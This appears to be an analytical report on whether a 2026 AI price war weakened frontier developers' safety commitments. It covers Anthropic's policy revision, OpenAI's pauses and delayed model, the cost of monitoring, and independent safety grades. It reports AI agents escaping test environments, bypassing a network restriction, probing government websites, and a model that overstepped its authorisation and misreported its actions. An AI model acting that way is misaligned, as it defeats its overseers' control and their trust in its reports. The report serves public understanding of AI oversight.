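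Anthropic went further when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had implied since 2023 that the company would pause if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

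Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for changing its policy that had less to do with competition. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards it had planned for later models. The table compares the old and new policies and draws partly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund.

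| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Implied promise to pause | Promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its closest rivals have strong safeguards |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | Commitment for later models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI able to do a junior researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No such case required |
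| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Published goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| A rival's better safeguard | No promise to match it | Significant effort to match it if the cost is similar |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against biological weapons. The old promise also had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

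Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the revision at first but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic will be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, which would have protected safety spending in a price war. The February version had no such minimum. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

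A shakeout could make the new promises more likely to apply. Suppose each rival independently has a 70% chance of having strong safeguards. With five rivals, the chance that all of them do is 17%, so Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches them would rarely take effect. With two rivals, the chance is 49%. A clear lead should also be more common with fewer competitors. However, one careless developer of a comparable model anywhere in the world would release Anthropic from the promise to match its rivals.

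Neither company gave falling prices as a reason. Both were worried about rivals with more capable or less protected models. That problem would arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model even if AI were free.

### What OpenAI paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume, and moved safety research to new, more secure systems first. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

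OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's possible cyberattack ability as its reasons, and said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. But it kept releasing models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. It released the model a few days later with stronger safeguards.

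The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that OpenAI was training to find information got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. OpenAI announced the pause five days later, the same day it disclosed several incidents involving US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

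Three days after that announcement, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but did worse than its predecessor in two tests, which measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A commercially useful improvement may therefore have come with the behaviour that made the model unsafe.

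Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. In a longer price war, the same company could decide differently, and no US law would require it to explain why.

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it proposed making some of its restraint more routine by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

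By November, an OpenAI model had to pass one safety review before employees could use it outside the research environment and another before public release. A central system could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its demand for stronger evidence slows releases.

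OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered outside evaluators the same access as employees to check the company's safety work, but its pilot programme with four outside groups appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What the delays cost

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but released GPT-6.2 in November, a delay of roughly a month. At the end of November, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, 20% below its internal target. That is a gap of about $1 billion a month.

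If the missing model caused the entire gap, the delay cost about $1 billion in revenue, equal to a week of OpenAI's operating losses. The true cost was probably lower, because revenue stayed flat even after GPT-6.2 came out. If the delay reduced sales by 5%, it cost about $200 million. Neither figure includes customers who switched to a rival in October and never came back, or the losses OpenAI may have avoided by not releasing a deceptive model.

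Holding back one model for a month could therefore cost a developer about as much as one quarter's price cuts and discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. A developer already losing money to price cuts would presumably be less willing to delay a release.

The cost of the training pause is harder to estimate. On its adjusted figures, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, or $230 million a day. If a quarter of that paid for the work it paused, leaving those resources idle for 11 days would have cost about $600 million. But OpenAI may have been able to use the paused chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If it could reuse the chips this way,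 the pause cost much less and is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first seems.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. That is a smaller share of all computing power than the fifth of a computing cluster described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring it would add 6%, as much as Anthropic reported spending on safety research. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, so it took on this expense in the same months that it cut prices.

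### Safeguards on cheaper models

A developer can also save money by giving its cheaper models weaker safeguards than its expensive ones. Anthropic says it gave Opus 5.5, one of the cheaper models released on 22 September, the same level of safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the more expensive Fable 5.1. According to Nolan, Anthropic also said that outside groups had evaluated Opus 5.5 and that the model had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far. The company doesn't appear to have said how much the safeguards and testing cost.

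Once a developer has built safeguards for its best model, reusing them in other models is relatively cheap. A large developer can spread the cost over several products, unlike a smaller one with a single model. That would give the survivors of a shakeout an advantage, but only in the kinds of safety that carry over from one model to the next.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

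This kind of safeguard suits an open-weight model, because Moonshot can't monitor or withdraw the copies that people download. Someone with the right data could still train the missing skills back in. The model was also still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot's restraint only slowed the growth of the danger. But Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that customers can see, even though it competes largely on price and performance.

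### Possible reasons for the tightening

Security incidents seem the most likely main cause. OpenAI cited them in its explanations, and the September pause began on the day one happened. They also affected Anthropic, which reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July and August and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside the test environment, though it said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, the move would amount to $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

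Lawsuits came too late to explain the pauses directly. California sued OpenAI in mid-November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their test environments, and asked a court to order better safeguards. OpenAI published its account of the new reviews a couple of days later, but it had already held back GPT-6.1 in September. The threat of a lawsuit may still have mattered earlier, because OpenAI's lawyers could have seen one coming.

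Government pressed developers in both directions. Lawmakers wanted them to slow down, and the day before AI executives met President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1. But Trump had just told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Laws may have had a steadier influence. OpenAI has a separate document showing how its practices meet the laws of California and the European Union, but it says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

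The coming share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could have made them either more or less careful. Mills reports that both companies were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. But a serious accident shortly before a listing could cost the owners far more than a month's delay would. According to Siddiqui, resignations and public warnings from former researchers also put pressure on OpenAI.

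The price cuts probably didn't cause the September pause, because OpenAI started the pause two days before it cut prices. Its managers would have known about the cuts in advance, but that gave them no obvious reason to stop training. Prices could still have mattered, since a developer with larger margins might have paused for longer or also held back GPT-6 Astra.

Better models may also have caused both the price cuts and the incidents. When a developer releases a new flagship, it can sell a model almost as good for less, and the new flagship is better at escaping from a test environment. Prices and safety measures would then change at the same time even if neither affected the other.

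Most of the decisions to tighten came from OpenAI, so the record mostly reflects one company. It also covers too little time, because companies usually plan research budgets months in advance, and a price war that intensified in September might not affect safety teams until 2027. Anthropic's 6% figure comes from July, before the price cuts, so it can't show their effect.

OpenAI held back a finished model while it was losing more money than it earned, which disproves the strongest pessimistic view, that a developer in a price war will always release whatever it has. But OpenAI had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it wasn't in the position of the small airlines in Rose's study or a memory maker unable to afford its next fab.

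### Developers that were absorbed or gave up

The clearest exits so far provide little evidence about safety spending, because the companies that left had published little about it. In an earlier price war in China, in 2024, larger rivals responded to DeepSeek's low prices, and Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. By early 2025, the start-up 01.AI had stopped training very large models, and part of its team had moved to Alibaba. Another start-up, Baichuan, had turned to medical AI.

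Neither company is on the evaluator METR's list of twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, so neither had a published policy to drop when it retreated. Neither seems to have said what happened to any safety staff, so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba gained a safety team or only engineers.

Inflection is a better-documented case. In May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, Inflection joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety policy. METR's list of companies that have done so includes Microsoft, where the staff had gone, but not Inflection, which apparently didn't keep its promise. This probably did little harm, since Inflection was no longer competing to build the most capable models. A failed developer that sold its model to a less careful buyer could do more damage, because a voluntary safety policy doesn't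 automatically bind the buyer.

xAI had trouble with safety before SpaceX took it over in February 2026. It published a draft safety policy in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May for the final version and released it in August. In January 2026, CNN reported that three people had recently left its already small safety team. A month later, former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety.

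SpaceX gave xAI more money, but there is little public evidence that much of it went to safety. xAI did sign the White House accord in September 2026, but the accord has no penalties. This is some evidence that a financially stronger parent company won't automatically spend more on safety.

### Independent ratings of large and small developers

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers' safety practices several times since 2024. The table shows the overall grades from the first three rounds, on a scale from A (best) to F.

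| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

Most safety grades rose during 2025, when AI prices were already falling, so they show no sign of a general decline. The gap between the leaders and the rest remained at the end of the year. By the summer of 2026, xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral were receiving failing grades.

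Company size explains only part of the gap. The smaller developers mostly did badly, but Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, did no better than xAI. Anthropic came first in all three editions, although Google had far more money and computing power. Which developers survive a shakeout could therefore matter more than how many do. If Google, Meta and SpaceX survived because they could afford to lose money for longest, the survivors' average grade would be lower than if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic survived.

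The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, commented publicly on OpenAI's 2025 revision, so it isn't a neutral observer. Its methods have also changed between editions, so a small change in a grade may mean nothing. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer can raise its grade by publishing a policy without spending more on safety.
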